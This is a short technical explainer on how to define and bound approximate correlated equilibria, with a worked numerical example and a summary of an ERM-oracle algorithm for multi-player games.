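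For a correlated equilibrium, each recommendation has its own response and its own error. Suppose the mediator recommends policy A to a player 90% of the time and policy B 10% of the time. Both measured gains are 0, and the oracle errors are at most 0.02 after A and 0.50 after B. There are three ways to state the resulting bound:

| What we measure | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Largest gain after hearing a recommendation | 0.50 |
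| Largest gain after weighting each by its recommendation's probability | 0.05 |
| Average gain over all recommendations | 0.068 |

The first two correspond to different definitions of an approximate correlated equilibrium. Marris and colleagues use the second because it is easier to compute with, and they sum the third over the players to measure distance from a correlated equilibrium. Anyone who claims a "0.05-correlated equilibrium" therefore needs to state which definition they are using, since this player might still gain 0.50 whenever it receives the rarer recommendation.

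*Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* extends its two-player algorithm to games with many players, where it finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, again with an error proportional to ε. For games with payoffs of 0 or 1, the bound on the number of rounds is exponential in nd/ε³, where n is the number of players and d measures the complexity of the payoffs.
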